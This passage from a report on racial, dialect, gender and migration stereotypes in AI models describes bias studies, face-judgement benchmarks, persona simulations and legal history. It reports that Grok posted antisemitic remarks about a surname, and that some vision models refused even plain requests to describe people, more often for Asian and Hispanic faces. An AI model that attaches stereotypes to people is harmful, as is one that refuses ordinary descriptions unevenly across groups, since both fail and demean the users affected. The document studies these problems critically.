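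Not all of the largest gaps are evidence of a racial stereotype. "Professional tone" is partly a question about formality, and many people would call any colloquial text less formal without having a view about who wrote it. The experiment didn't include an informal style that readers associate with White speakers for comparison. Adding dialect features wherever the grammar allowed may have produced sentences with more of them than real speakers would use. Törnberg also mixed the two versions in batches of ten, which may have sharpened the contrast.

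Other answers are harder to explain by formality. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, linked 22 percent of the dialect introductions with prison and none of the standard ones. It linked 27 percent of the dialect introductions with drug use, compared with 0.4 percent of the standard ones. The content was the same in both versions, and informal grammar is not evidence that someone has been to prison. Llama was the most extreme of the 19 models, but 16 of them also judged dialect speakers less intelligent, by 18 points on average.

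Developers' own tests can miss this. The system cards that companies publish with new models have commonly reported scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In a typical question, two people of different ethnicity are near the scene of a crime, the text gives no clue which of them did it, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, report that the models usually chose that answer. Both models are also among Törnberg's 19, all of which penalised the dialect. The two results are compatible because BBQ names or describes the groups openly, while a dialect only hints at one.

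Models also stereotype speakers of dialects outside the United States. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Bui and colleagues had models match speakers of German regional dialects with adjectives from a fixed list. The models tended to choose "uneducated" and "careless", and these associations carried over to simulated hiring decisions. The associations were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it, the reverse of the American pattern. Perhaps developers have trained models to avoid open hostility towards Black Americans and have given less thought to speakers of German dialects.

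Straattaal, or "street language", developed among young people in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean languages. Oldenhof and colleagues tested 83 Dutch speakers with an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words, and with a rating task. They gave models the same rating task and a word-matching task based on the association test. People and models both linked Straattaal words strongly with people from migrant backgrounds, and in the word-matching task the link was stronger in larger and newer models.

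This link belongs to the second of the four steps, sorting people by a sign of difference. It is not yet a stereotype about character, since Straattaal did emerge among young people from migrant families. But through it, a word like *doekoe*, meaning money, could lead a model to whatever it associates with migrants. Oldenhof and colleagues also warn against reading the "implicit" result too literally. The word refers to fast, automatic thinking in people, but for a model it means only that the researchers asked indirectly.

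### Faces

A face gives a model much more information than a name does, and researchers can't swap the face in a photograph while leaving everything else unchanged. Tests on images therefore compare averages over many pictures, and their results are harder to interpret.

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, introduced GRAS, a benchmark covering gender, race, age and skin tone. They chose 100 traits that can't be seen in a photograph, half of them positive, such as "honest", and half negative, such as "cruel". They then asked five vision-language models whether the person in each of 5,010 pictures had each trait, wording the question in five ways, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "Yes". The models were all small and open: BLIP-2, PaliGemma 2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-multimodal. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023.

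The benchmark's headline score counts the traits on which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over the four attributes:

score = ¼ × Σ (over attributes) Σ (over traits) [1 if p ≤ 0.05 for at least one of the five wordings, otherwise 0]

The five models scored between 98 and 100 on a scale where 0 is meant to indicate a perfectly unbiased model and 100 the most biased possible. Malik and colleagues describe the models as highly biased.

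The score can count chance results as bias, and it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Each trait is tested with five wordings and fails if any of them gives a p-value at or below 0.05, which happens by chance in one test in 20. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still fail on 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, of traits. The wordings are closely related, so the true figure is probably lower, though not zero. With a sample this large, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. A score of 98 means that the models reacted to the groups differently on nearly every trait, but the typical difference could be a hundredth of a percentage point or thirty points.

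For each group, the table gives the percentage of the 50 negative traits for which a model's average "Yes" probability was higher for that group than for everyone, in at least one wording.

| Faces labelled | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 92 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Black | 26 | 98 | 46 | 66 | 84 |
| White | 58 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 98 |
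| Latino | 84 | 0 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 36 | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Indian | 36 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| East Asian | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only the Middle Eastern row is consistently high. For every other group except Indian and East Asian, at least one model attached most of the negative traits and another attached few or none. The Middle Eastern result fits the link between Middle Eastern faces and crime-related captions that the LAION-400M team found in web images. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of facial expressions. If the people in the Middle Eastern photographs smiled less, that could raise their scores for "unfriendly" without any ethnic stereotype, though it seems unlikely to explain nearly all 50 traits.

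Results by skin tone came from a different set of photographs. Four of the models gave each of the three darkest tones above-average probabilities on more than 80 percent of negative traits. For BLIP-2, the figure was about 80 percent for two of those tones but 10 percent for the darkest. Positive traits went mostly to light-to-medium tones, and few went to the lightest.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji report 13 experiments, with four models and nearly 8,000 trials, on judgements based on the shape of a face. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reliably judged some faces more competent or trustworthy than others, as people do, and extended these judgements to related traits. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, for the psychology news site PsyPost, says that the models also used faces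 to judge who was likely to commit a crime. A French account, *Les IA GPT-4o, Gemini et Claude jugent les visages*, lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models that judge faces this way.

The cue in these experiments is a facial feature, and a model can react to it without placing the person in any ethnic group. Some of the gaps between groups in GRAS might therefore come from a jaw shape or brow height that happened to be more common in one set of photographs, rather than from inferred ethnicity. Both explanations can be true, because many racial stereotypes have treated a feature as a sign of character. Separating them would require pictures that vary the feature within each group.

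Larger models may still have this problem. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compares versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. The more widely people in a society shared a bias about faces, the more strongly CLIP models showed it. Impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the versions with the largest training sets. Together with the Dutch result, this suggests that models trained on more text and pictures learn subtler versions of what people already believe, at least until developers train against them.

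### Refusing some groups more than others

A model can also decline to describe someone. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested this as part of a wider audit of six vision-language models, all old or small: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, Phi-3.5-Vision and GPT-4o-mini. For each of five ethnic groups, the team generated ten pictures of people in everyday settings, such as a man cooking in a kitchen. They asked each model ten questions about each picture and sampled ten answers to each question. Six questions asked for a description, and four invited a judgement, for instance about personality.

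Liao and colleagues looked for cases where one model keeps giving the same answer and the other models give different ones. A language model groups together answers that mean the same thing. If p_j is the share of a model's ten answers that fall in group j, its confidence is

confidence = ½ × (1 − entropy / log 10) + ½ × (largest p_j), where entropy = −Σ p_j log p_j

Confidence is 1 when all ten answers mean the same thing. Divergence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's distribution of answers over the groups is from the average distribution of the other five models. The suspicion score is the product of the two, and the team reviewed every case that scored 0.6 or more. If one model always describes a man as looking untrustworthy and no other model ever does, the score is 1. If all six always do, the divergence is 0 and so is the score. VISTA therefore can't detect a stereotype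 that every model shares, such as the penalty for African American English in Törnberg's 19 models.

LLaVA-NeXT had 42 flagged cases among its 500 pairings of a question with a picture of a person, while the other models each had between one and 14. When asked what positive qualities it saw in a Black person, LLaVA-NeXT linked skin tone and facial symmetry to personal qualities, while InternVL2 added that a picture doesn't reveal personality. Of the 42 cases, 34 came from the four questions that invited a judgement, so the user's question matters a good deal. The average suspicion score was between 0.30 and 0.32 for all five groups. LLaVA-NeXT apparently inferred character from people's looks whether they were Black, Middle Eastern or White, and the audit doesn't show that it judged any one group more negatively.

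The clearest differences between groups were in refusals. Four of the models refused at most 2.2 percent of questions about any group. The other two refused often:

| Model | Asian | Hispanic | White | Black | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 49.1% |

Within a single model, refusal rates differed by about 15 points between the groups it refused most and least. The paper's summary gives a wider range, "from 0 to 65% across groups", but that mostly reflects differences between models. Each rate is based on 1,000 answers about only ten pictures, so one or two unusual pictures could shift it. The gap remained, though, when the team used real photographs, again ten per group. Qwen2-VL mostly gave a disclaimer about judging people by appearance, while Phi-3.5-Vision more often declined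 outright, even for requests such as "Describe this person."

Newer image generators also refuse requests for some ethnicities more often than others. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked two of them to alter 1,002 computer-generated faces to look Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and also gay or straight. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini still refused between 17 and 30 percent of requests after five tries, depending on the set of faces, and sometimes refused a request on one try and complied on another. The models refused requests for Asian and Hispanic faces more often than requests for Black or White ones. Similarly, in VISTA, the two models that often refused did so most for Asian faces, followed by Hispanic ones.

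It's unclear why the models refuse more requests about these two groups. Developers may have trained them on more examples of sensitive requests about those groups, or the models may recognise the groups with higher confidence and so apply a rule about race more readily. In the commission's terms, a model that refuses in this way sorts people and treats them differently without visibly attributing any character to them. A blind user who relied on Phi-3.5-Vision to describe photographs of friends would get less help with photographs of Asian friends.

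Declining to label people doesn't stop a model from picturing a group in a particular way. Both image models in the experiment by Datta and colleagues nearly always refused to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, but often complied when asked to make a face look gay. A simple classifier could tell the Hispanic versions of the faces from the White versions with 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure alone doesn't prove that the pictures are stereotyped, since any edit that followed the request would make them easy to tell apart. The character descriptions that models wrote from the edited pictures are more relevant. They differed systematically with the assigned identity, although the edited faces came from the same originals. In one example, a face edited to look Hispanic and gay became Javier, a guitarist and community organiser who leads local clean-ups. The description is flattering,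 but the model had only a face to base his name, job and music on.

### Speaking for a group

Some companies and researchers now ask models to answer surveys as if they were members of a group. The model is told the ethnicity and doesn't have to infer it, but its answers show how it portrays people in that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether such answers resemble what members say about themselves or what outsiders imagine they would say.

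The study covered 16 identities, including Black, White and Asian, and recruited 3,200 Americans. For each identity, 100 people who had it answered questions for themselves, and 100 people who did not have it answered as they thought someone with it would. Most of those answering as "a Black person" without being Black were White. Of those answering as "a White person" without being White, about half were Black and most of the rest were Asian or Hispanic. Four models were instructed to speak from the perspective of the identity and answered the same questions 100 times each. The questions covered what it is like to be such a person in America today, whether certain messages were offensive, and politics, which for the racial groups meant healthcare and criminal justice.

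Before comparing the answers, the researchers deleted phrases such as "as a Black person", which would have made the match too easy. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model for sentences, then turned each answer into a list of numbers. The distance between two answers a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This distance is close to 0 for answers with similar meaning. For each of the model's answers, they found the nearest answer from a member and the nearest from an outsider, then tested whether the average distance was significantly smaller for one group than for the other. They used five other measures, based on shared words, average distances and where each answer fell on a five-point scale. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America.

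Among racial groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers most clearly for White people, in 23 of 24 comparisons. Non-binary people (16 of 24) and people with impaired vision (18 of 24) showed the same pattern, but the Black and Asian personas did not show it consistently across the models. On political questions, even the White persona was closer to outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and on the offensive messages the effect disappeared. Agreement between members and outsiders does not explain the inconsistent result for Black personas, because their answers differed more clearly for Black people and Black women than for many other identities.

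Wang and colleagues think the cause is in the training text. Web pages rarely state their author's ethnicity, so someone who isn't White may well have written a phrase such as "a White person". White Americans tend to treat their own race as the norm and seldom mention it, so other people write much of the text that does. A test with names gives this explanation some support. When the researchers told the models to speak as Darnell Pierre instead of as "a Black man", the answers generally moved closer to those of Black participants, with a few exceptions. White names helped less. Names may help because, unlike ethnicity, they do appear beside what authors write.

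The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Wang and colleagues blame the training penalty, which they say rewards the most likely text, but this seems at most part of the explanation. The penalty is the same negative logarithm that image classifiers use, and when half of all writers say one thing and half another, a model minimises it by giving each a probability of one half. A model that did this perfectly would be as varied as the people it learned from. The later training that makes chatbots polite and consistent is a likelier cause, and Wang and colleagues also mention it for the GPT models. But one of their four models, a version of Llama retrained without the moralising answers, was also less varied than people, so later training can't be the full explanation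 either.

Some personas were close to caricature. GPT-4 opened answers with "Hey sis" when given the persona of a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when given that of a White man. Llama 2 began most of its answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl".

All four models date from 2023. In newer tests, the style of such answers still varies by group, although the opinions in them may hardly change. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares five models describing themselves as members of different groups. Answers for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less than those for other groups and contained more marked words, which are words that distinguish a group's descriptions from the rest. Up to 10.5 percent of the Hispanic self-descriptions and biographies were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other racial group, although many Hispanic Americans speak mainly English.

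By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests a model's predictions of how groups answered Pew surveys, a long-running series of American opinion polls. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real views. Racial attributes had the weakest effect. So a model may use Spanish when it plays a Hispanic voter and still predict nearly the same opinions as for anyone else. A reader could mistake the Spanish for a sign that the model knows what Hispanic voters think.

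### Grok and the surname

In July 2025, all of this happened in public, to someone who had not asked. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and answers users' posts on the social network X. That month, floods in Texas killed children at a summer camp, and an account under the name Cindy Steinberg posted messages celebrating their deaths. The events then ran as follows:

1. A user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was.
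2. Grok answered that she was Cindy Steinberg. The woman apparently had nothing to do with the account, which seems to have been a hoax.
3. Grok treated the surname as Jewish and added "every damn time", a catchphrase that antisemites use to suggest that Jews are behind whatever they are complaining about.
4. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-White activism.

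In other posts that day, Grok praised Hitler. xAI deleted many of the posts and apologised on July 12.

Grok misidentified the woman and, separately, disparaged someone because of their surname. Identifying her correctly would have prevented the remark about her, but Grok would still have made the same remark about the next person called Steinberg.

xAI blamed a change to code that ran before the language model, which had been live for 16 hours. The change brought back old instructions, among them to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts. The company removed the instructions and said that the underlying model was not at fault.

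That explains why Grok said such things on that day and not the day before. It doesn't fully explain where the content came from, because the lines that xAI published mention neither Jews nor surnames. Some of it probably came from posts in the same conversations, as xAI said. But Grok also had to connect the name Steinberg with being Jewish and "every damn time" with its antisemitic meaning, and it could have learned both connections from its training text. Chatbots without such instructions have related associations, so deleting a few lines would not remove them. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (*Jewish Chronicle*), reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots more likely to link Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to link them with warmth. These associations are much milder than what Grok wrote,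 but they fit the same old stereotype of Jews as powerful and cold.

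## How do gender and migration change the stereotype?

Törnberg's models rated speakers with Hispanic names as poorer and less self-disciplined than speakers with White names, but an average over a whole ethnic group may describe neither its men nor its women. The stereotype may also change if an observer takes the person for an immigrant. A stereotype of a combined group, such as immigrant women, is intersectional when it is not the sum of the stereotypes of women and of immigrants. Tests that examine one trait at a time can miss such stereotypes.

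### One trait at a time

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, named the problem intersectionality after reading how American courts had handled lawsuits by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued the carmaker over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964 and laid off the newest workers first, so when it cut jobs in a recession, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost theirs. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were White. It dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company, and refused to let them combine the two claims. In Crenshaw's reading, the court took White women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's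 as the standard for race discrimination, which protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that a program decides which of 1,000 job applicants to invite to an interview, with these results:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| White | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
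| Everyone | 180 of 400 (45%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

A test for ethnicity compares invitation rates of 45 and 50 percent, and so does a test for gender. A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The lower rate is nine-tenths of the higher, so the program passes both tests, and neither difference is statistically significant. But the program invites Black women at three-fifths the rate of everyone else, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

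The same table shows what "not the sum of its parts" means. Being Black lowers the chance of an interview by 20 points among women and makes no difference among men. If the penalties for being Black and for being a woman added up, being Black would lower the chance by the same amount for women and men. The 20-point difference is the intersectional effect.

Testing combined groups can make discrimination harder to detect, because each added trait divides the same people into smaller groups. In a second case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court held that a plaintiff who complained of discrimination as a Black woman could not represent all the women at the company, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. Black women held between 0 and 2.2 percent of the first-level supervisor jobs, but promoting two more would have brought them up to the expected number, so the court saw no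 proof of discrimination. Crenshaw acknowledges that some courts did better, including a federal appeals court that held in 1980 that the law protects Black women as a distinct group.

### Gendered stereotypes of immigrants

In the 1990s, American campaigns against immigration focused on women. Politicians portrayed poor immigrant women, especially Mexican women, as mothers whose children would fill the country's schools and hospitals, and the federal reforms of 1996 made many immigrant women ineligible for benefits. *Latino immigrant men and the deportation crisis* (Golash-Boza and Hondagneu-Sotelo, 2013) argues that the imagined danger then shifted from women to men. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials spoke of terrorists and "criminal aliens". Deportations, which had averaged about 20,000 a year from 1900 to 1990, reached 409,849 in 2012. According to the paper, nearly all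 the people deported were working-class men from Latin America and the Caribbean.

The evidence is firmer on region than on gender. In 2011, 97 percent of deportees came from the Americas. But the government stopped publishing deportees' gender after 1997, when almost 16 percent were women, so Golash-Boza and Hondagneu-Sotelo rely on studies of single countries for later years. Men made up 95 percent of deportees in a study in El Salvador, and 98.5 percent in a Jamaican study that covered only people deported after criminal convictions. *The Racialization of "Illegality"* (Menjívar, 2021) reports a lower share of men, 79.4 percent, among immigration detainees. These figures support describing the group as mostly men, but "nearly all men" may be too strong.

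These totals cannot show that a stereotype caused the imbalance. If one did, it most likely acted through the police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people from inside the country, had only about 5,000 officers for raids on homes and workplaces, and depended on police forces and jails to find people. Its yearly arrests through four programmes that relied on police and jails rose from 11,000 in 2004 to 289,000 in 2011. If local police stop Latino men more often than others, more Latino men will be deported, even if no immigration officer is prejudiced.

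American news magazines showed immigrants in much the same way. Silber Mohamed and Farris (2019), in *"Bad Hombres"?*, examined the pictures that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* ran with immigration stories between 2000 and 2010. Compared with the actual immigrant population, the magazines significantly over-represented Latino men and under-represented every other group. Latinos were less than half of immigrants, and women were about half. The figures exclude pictures of the large crowds at the 2006 immigration protests, where most marchers were Latino, so the magazines probably over-represented Latinos even more than the figures suggest.

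Latinas were scarce in these pictures and also in news pictures about poverty. Silber Mohamed and Farris cite a study covering 1992 to 2010, in which Latinas made up 3.8 percent of the people shown in poverty pictures but 15.7 percent of the country's poor. A model trained on such pictures and their captions would get many examples linking "immigrant" with Latino men and few examples of any kind about Latina immigrants. It could then form a sharper stereotype of the men, though nobody has traced a model's associations back to these magazines.

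Employers' stereotype of Mexican workers is more favourable, and it also differs by gender. *Gender, race, and nationality in the making of Mexican migrant labor* (2008) combines a survey of 110 American employers with interviews. Employers preferred Mexican workers because they thought recent immigrants worked harder, a preference that also reflected their ideas about native-born and Black workers. They saw the men as "providers" and the women as good, docile workers, except when the women had "domestic" issues such as families, so having a family counted in a man's favour but against a woman. An employer with these views could hire many Mexican men and women and still turn away mothers, and counting Mexican or female employees would not reveal this.

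The older image of the immigrant mother has also persisted as the stereotype has shifted towards men. *Looking "Illegal"*, in the magazine *Contexts*, describes the sociologist San Juanita García's interviews with 60 women of Mexican origin in Houston, half of them immigrants and half Mexican Americans. Women in both groups said people treated them as undocumented at work, in schools, in the courts and in hospitals. People kept asking whether they spoke English, called them an ethnic slur and questioned their plans to have children. García interviewed no men, so we cannot tell from her study how much of this treatment was specific to women, though strangers rarely ask men to justify having children.

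### Who looks undocumented

García's Mexican American participants faced assumptions about their immigration status, which isn't visible. Racialized illegality is the assumption, based on looks, name or speech, that a person lacks legal status. Menjívar traces it to both law and stereotypes. Laws that don't mention ethnicity define who is in the country illegally, and enforcement then concentrates on certain groups. News reports show those groups, and the public comes to treat membership in them as evidence of being in the country illegally.

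Arizona gave this a legal form in 2010 with a state law that required police to check a person's immigration status if, during a lawful stop, they had "reasonable suspicion" that the person was in the country illegally. Officers needed visible signs to base that suspicion on. Joseph Arpaio, the sheriff of Maricopa County, told Menjívar in 2011 that he was only enforcing the law and that many Latinos just happened to be "illegal". The courts found that his office had racially profiled the county's Latinos.

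Menjívar's national figures show the same concentration. Immigrants from Mexico, Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador make up 70 percent of the undocumented population but 90 percent of the people ICE removes. Chinese and Filipino immigrants each make up about 3 percent of the undocumented population but less than 0.5 percent of removals. Geography probably explains some of this, since removals include people caught near the Mexican border.

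The assumption affects people who are in the country legally. After the 2016 election, 66 percent of Hispanic permanent residents and 33 percent of Hispanics born in the United States worried that they or a relative would be deported. It also misses some people who lack papers. Undocumented Koreans in Los Angeles did not live with the daily fear of deportation that Mexicans described, because few people suspected them. But they hid their status, often did not know that others around them were also undocumented, and had less chance of organising. In research by Menjívar and others in Russia, Kyrgyz migrants were culturally closer to Russians than Tajiks or Uzbeks were and had an easier route to citizenship. Russians nevertheless saw them as darker and more foreign-looking, and officials stopped them more often to demand their papers.

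Documents can refute racialized illegality because it attributes a legal status to people, while most ethnic stereotypes attribute character traits. A clerk who wrongly assumes that a Mexican American customer is undocumented may still be right about her ethnicity, as the Canadian officials were in wartime.

Flores and Schachter, in *Who are the "Illegals"?*, tested which details prompt the inference. In November 2017, a representative sample of 1,500 non-Hispanic White Americans each read ten short sketches of fictional immigrants and guessed whether each immigrant was in the country illegally. A computer randomly assigned each immigrant's country of origin, education, English, police record, gender, age and other traits, with almost seven million possible combinations. Because of this random assignment, the average difference in guesses between sketches with and without a trait measures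 the effect of that trait alone.

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *White Americans see many immigrants as 'illegal' until proven otherwise, survey finds* (2018), respondents were more likely to suspect immigrants of being undocumented if they came from Mexico, El Salvador, Syria or Somalia, although most Syrians and Somalis in the country had legal status as refugees. They seldom suspected Europeans or Asians, who made up almost 20 percent of the undocumented population. A criminal record raised suspicion more than being Mexican did. White Republicans and Democrats agreed on nearly everything except government benefits. Receiving benefits made Republicans more suspicious, though the law bars undocumented immigrants from federal welfare. Schachter blames the Trump administration's rhetoric for the link between crime and suspected illegal status, but the survey cannot show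 that because it has no measurement from before the rhetoric began.

Zhirkov and Van De Hey (2025), in *Multidimensional Constructions of Target Groups and Their Political Implications*, repeated the experiment in December 2021 with 935 White Americans, who each rated 20 profiles from 0 to 10. Respondents thought immigrants were more likely to lack legal status if the profile described them as Hispanic, Asian, male, less educated, recently arrived, poor at English or having a police record, and less likely if it described them as Black. The result for Asians differs from that of the first experiment, perhaps because these profiles named a race but no country. Respondents who most strongly associated lacking legal status with being Hispanic or receiving benefits also wanted stricter enforcement, such as a border wall.

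The effect of being male matches the deportation figures. However, the published result averages over Hispanic, Asian, Black and White profiles, so it does not show whether the effect is intersectional. Suspicion might rise equally for all men or only for Hispanic men. Because the design is random, researchers could check this by calculating the effect of gender separately for each ethnicity.

### Migrants in language models

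Most tests of models vary a name, a nationality or a face. Few seem to use the words "immigrant" or "refugee" directly, and tests that combine these words with gender, such as "migrant woman", are even harder to find.

In the closest everyday test, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, now outdated) that the user was a newcomer to Canada with five years of work experience and asked what jobs they could get, changing only the country of origin. The suggested jobs' typical salaries averaged $46,000 for newcomers from the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, and $66,000 for those from New Zealand, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. ChatGPT suggested "administrative assistant" for all five countries in the first group and none in the second. In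 healthcare, it suggested "nursing assistant" to the first group and "nurse" to the second. The test was small (eight jobs per country), and the question mentioned neither the user's gender nor what kind of work they had done. Because every prompt described a newcomer, the test measured the effect of origin among immigrants but couldn't measure the effect of being an immigrant.

In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT models judged immigration applicants. They described Polish applicants as skilled workers who could contribute to industry, and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. In earlier American research, people had also given lower ratings to similar applicants from those three countries.

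An experiment from Ukraine comes closer to separating migration from ethnicity. *WarBias* (2026) tests stereotypes about internally displaced people, who have fled to another part of their own country and may share their new neighbours' nationality and ethnicity. It scores how often a model prefers the stereotyped claim to its opposite, so 50 percent means no preference. In Ukrainian, Gemma-3-12B, MamayLM-12B and Qwen3-8B scored 73.9, 72.3 and 68.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.6 percent in English but 36.1 percent in Ukrainian, where it preferred the opposite of the stereotype. A larger version of MamayLM had no overall preference in either language. So some small models do show stereotypes about displaced people as such, but this depends on the model and the language of the question.

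On gender, the most detailed evidence uses first names. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, chose ten names for each of 40 groups, such as Arab women or Japanese men, and combined them with 730 descriptions in three sentence patterns, which gave 876,000 sentences. They then measured how expected each sentence was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity:

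perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log P(word i | earlier words) )

Here m is the number of words (strictly, the word pieces a model works with) and P is the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means the sentence is more probable according to the model. Rare names raise the perplexity of any sentence, so Siddique and colleagues adjusted for each group's average perplexity. Their printed formula multiplies by that average, which would make the distortion worse, when it should divide by it. This is probably a misprint, because their adjustment clearly improved the results on a set of stereotypes that people had already labelled.

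Llama 3 associated "refugee" with Arab women's names, "terrorist" and "extremist" with Arab men's names, and "Muslim" with both. It also associated "macho" with Hispanic men, "shy" and "cute" with Japanese women, and "good at math" with Chinese women. The pattern for Arab names fits an old stereotype that Arab women need rescue and Arab men are dangerous. A single test for bias against Arabs may therefore mix pity for women with fear of men.

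The number of associations is weaker evidence than their content. Siddique and colleagues linked a description to a group if the group's score fell in the most extreme 1 percent, and 147 of the 730 descriptions (20 percent) were linked to at least one group. With 40 groups, random scores would link about a third of the descriptions to at least one group (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), so some of these links are probably noise. The link between Arab names and "Muslim" surely isn't, and the link with "terrorist" repeats a stereotype that other researchers have often documented. Arab men may also have just missed the threshold for "refugee", since the method records only whether a group passed it.

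Siddique and colleagues also had four models write character profiles for the names, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. A simple classifier identified the right group out of 40 from the profile alone for 18 percent of Llama 3 70B's profiles and 33 percent of GPT-4o's, while guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time. Religion helped the classifier most. Making a Japanese character Shinto is not insulting, but a model that makes every Arab man Muslim leaves out Arab Christians.

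*Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) included refugees in its tests for Germany and Egypt, and crossed each group with gender. It measured how readily 23 models associated a group with insults and other offensive language. The English and German models did this more for many marginalized groups than for dominant ones, while some Arabic models did it for both. Refugees were only one of six kinds of group, so this result doesn't show how much of the bias fell on them. Across all 270 marginalized groups and 25 countries in the study, the combined bias was high for Black women. The measurement often failed outside English. One model, Aya, gave unusable answers to 99 percent of the Arabic sentences when the instructions were also in Arabic.

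Tests of longer texts and pictures address migration only indirectly. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found anti-immigrant bias in stories that models wrote, including plots built around a saviour. *ViSAGe* (2024) tested image generators on nationalities, and their pictures of "a Mexican person" included dark skin and sombreros. These results don't show what a generator would add if prompted with "a Mexican immigrant" or "a Mexican refugee", or whether it would draw a man.

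### Jobs and countries from a face

Vision-language models also make gendered guesses from faces. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* gave five small open models 420 cropped photographs, 30 for each combination of seven ethnic labels and two genders, and had them choose each person's job from a list of 32. A cropped face contains almost no information about someone's job, so the choices mostly reflect what the models associate with faces. The models assigned "criminal" and "business owner" mainly to men, and "homemaker" and "social worker" mainly to women. They assigned those last two jobs to Indian women more than to women of any other group, a difference that a test of gender alone would have missed.

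By the paper's tally, the five models together answered "criminal" only eight times when they gave just a label, and five times when they also had to give a reason. One model gave a turban as its reason for "criminal", and another gave a turban as its reason for "homemaker". One of the five took a smile as a sign of an engineer on a man's face and of a homemaker on a woman's, so the smile probably didn't decide the answer. The models may have reacted to gender and produced a reason afterwards, so their explanations are poor evidence of which trait mattered.

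Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, had four models match photographs of faces to phrases such as "A person from China". The models chose from a list of up to ten countries for each ethnic label, and the United States was on both the White and Black lists. BLIP-2 matched 67 percent of White faces to the United States and 80 percent of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. Population can't explain the second figure, since Nigeria was also on the Black list and has far more people. LaCLIP, another of the four models, spread its choices more evenly.

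BLIP-2's choices look like a visual counterpart of racialized illegality, since the model treats a White face as American and a Black face as foreign. But a country is not a legal status, and the test doesn't show that the model would treat the Black person as an immigrant to the United States. The results are broken down by ethnic label, not by gender.

Madasu and colleagues also added character traits to the phrases, as in "A lazy person from Kenya". They report that BLIP-2 tied all the negative traits for Black faces to the Congo, but in their results "lazy" and "dangerous" went most often to Ethiopia. The Congo came first for "criminal", with 86 percent of Black faces, but also for "hardworking", with 91 percent. BLIP-2 seems to have chosen one of these two countries almost regardless of the trait, which is a crude stereotype about where Black people come from but not a specific association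 between the Congo and crime.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

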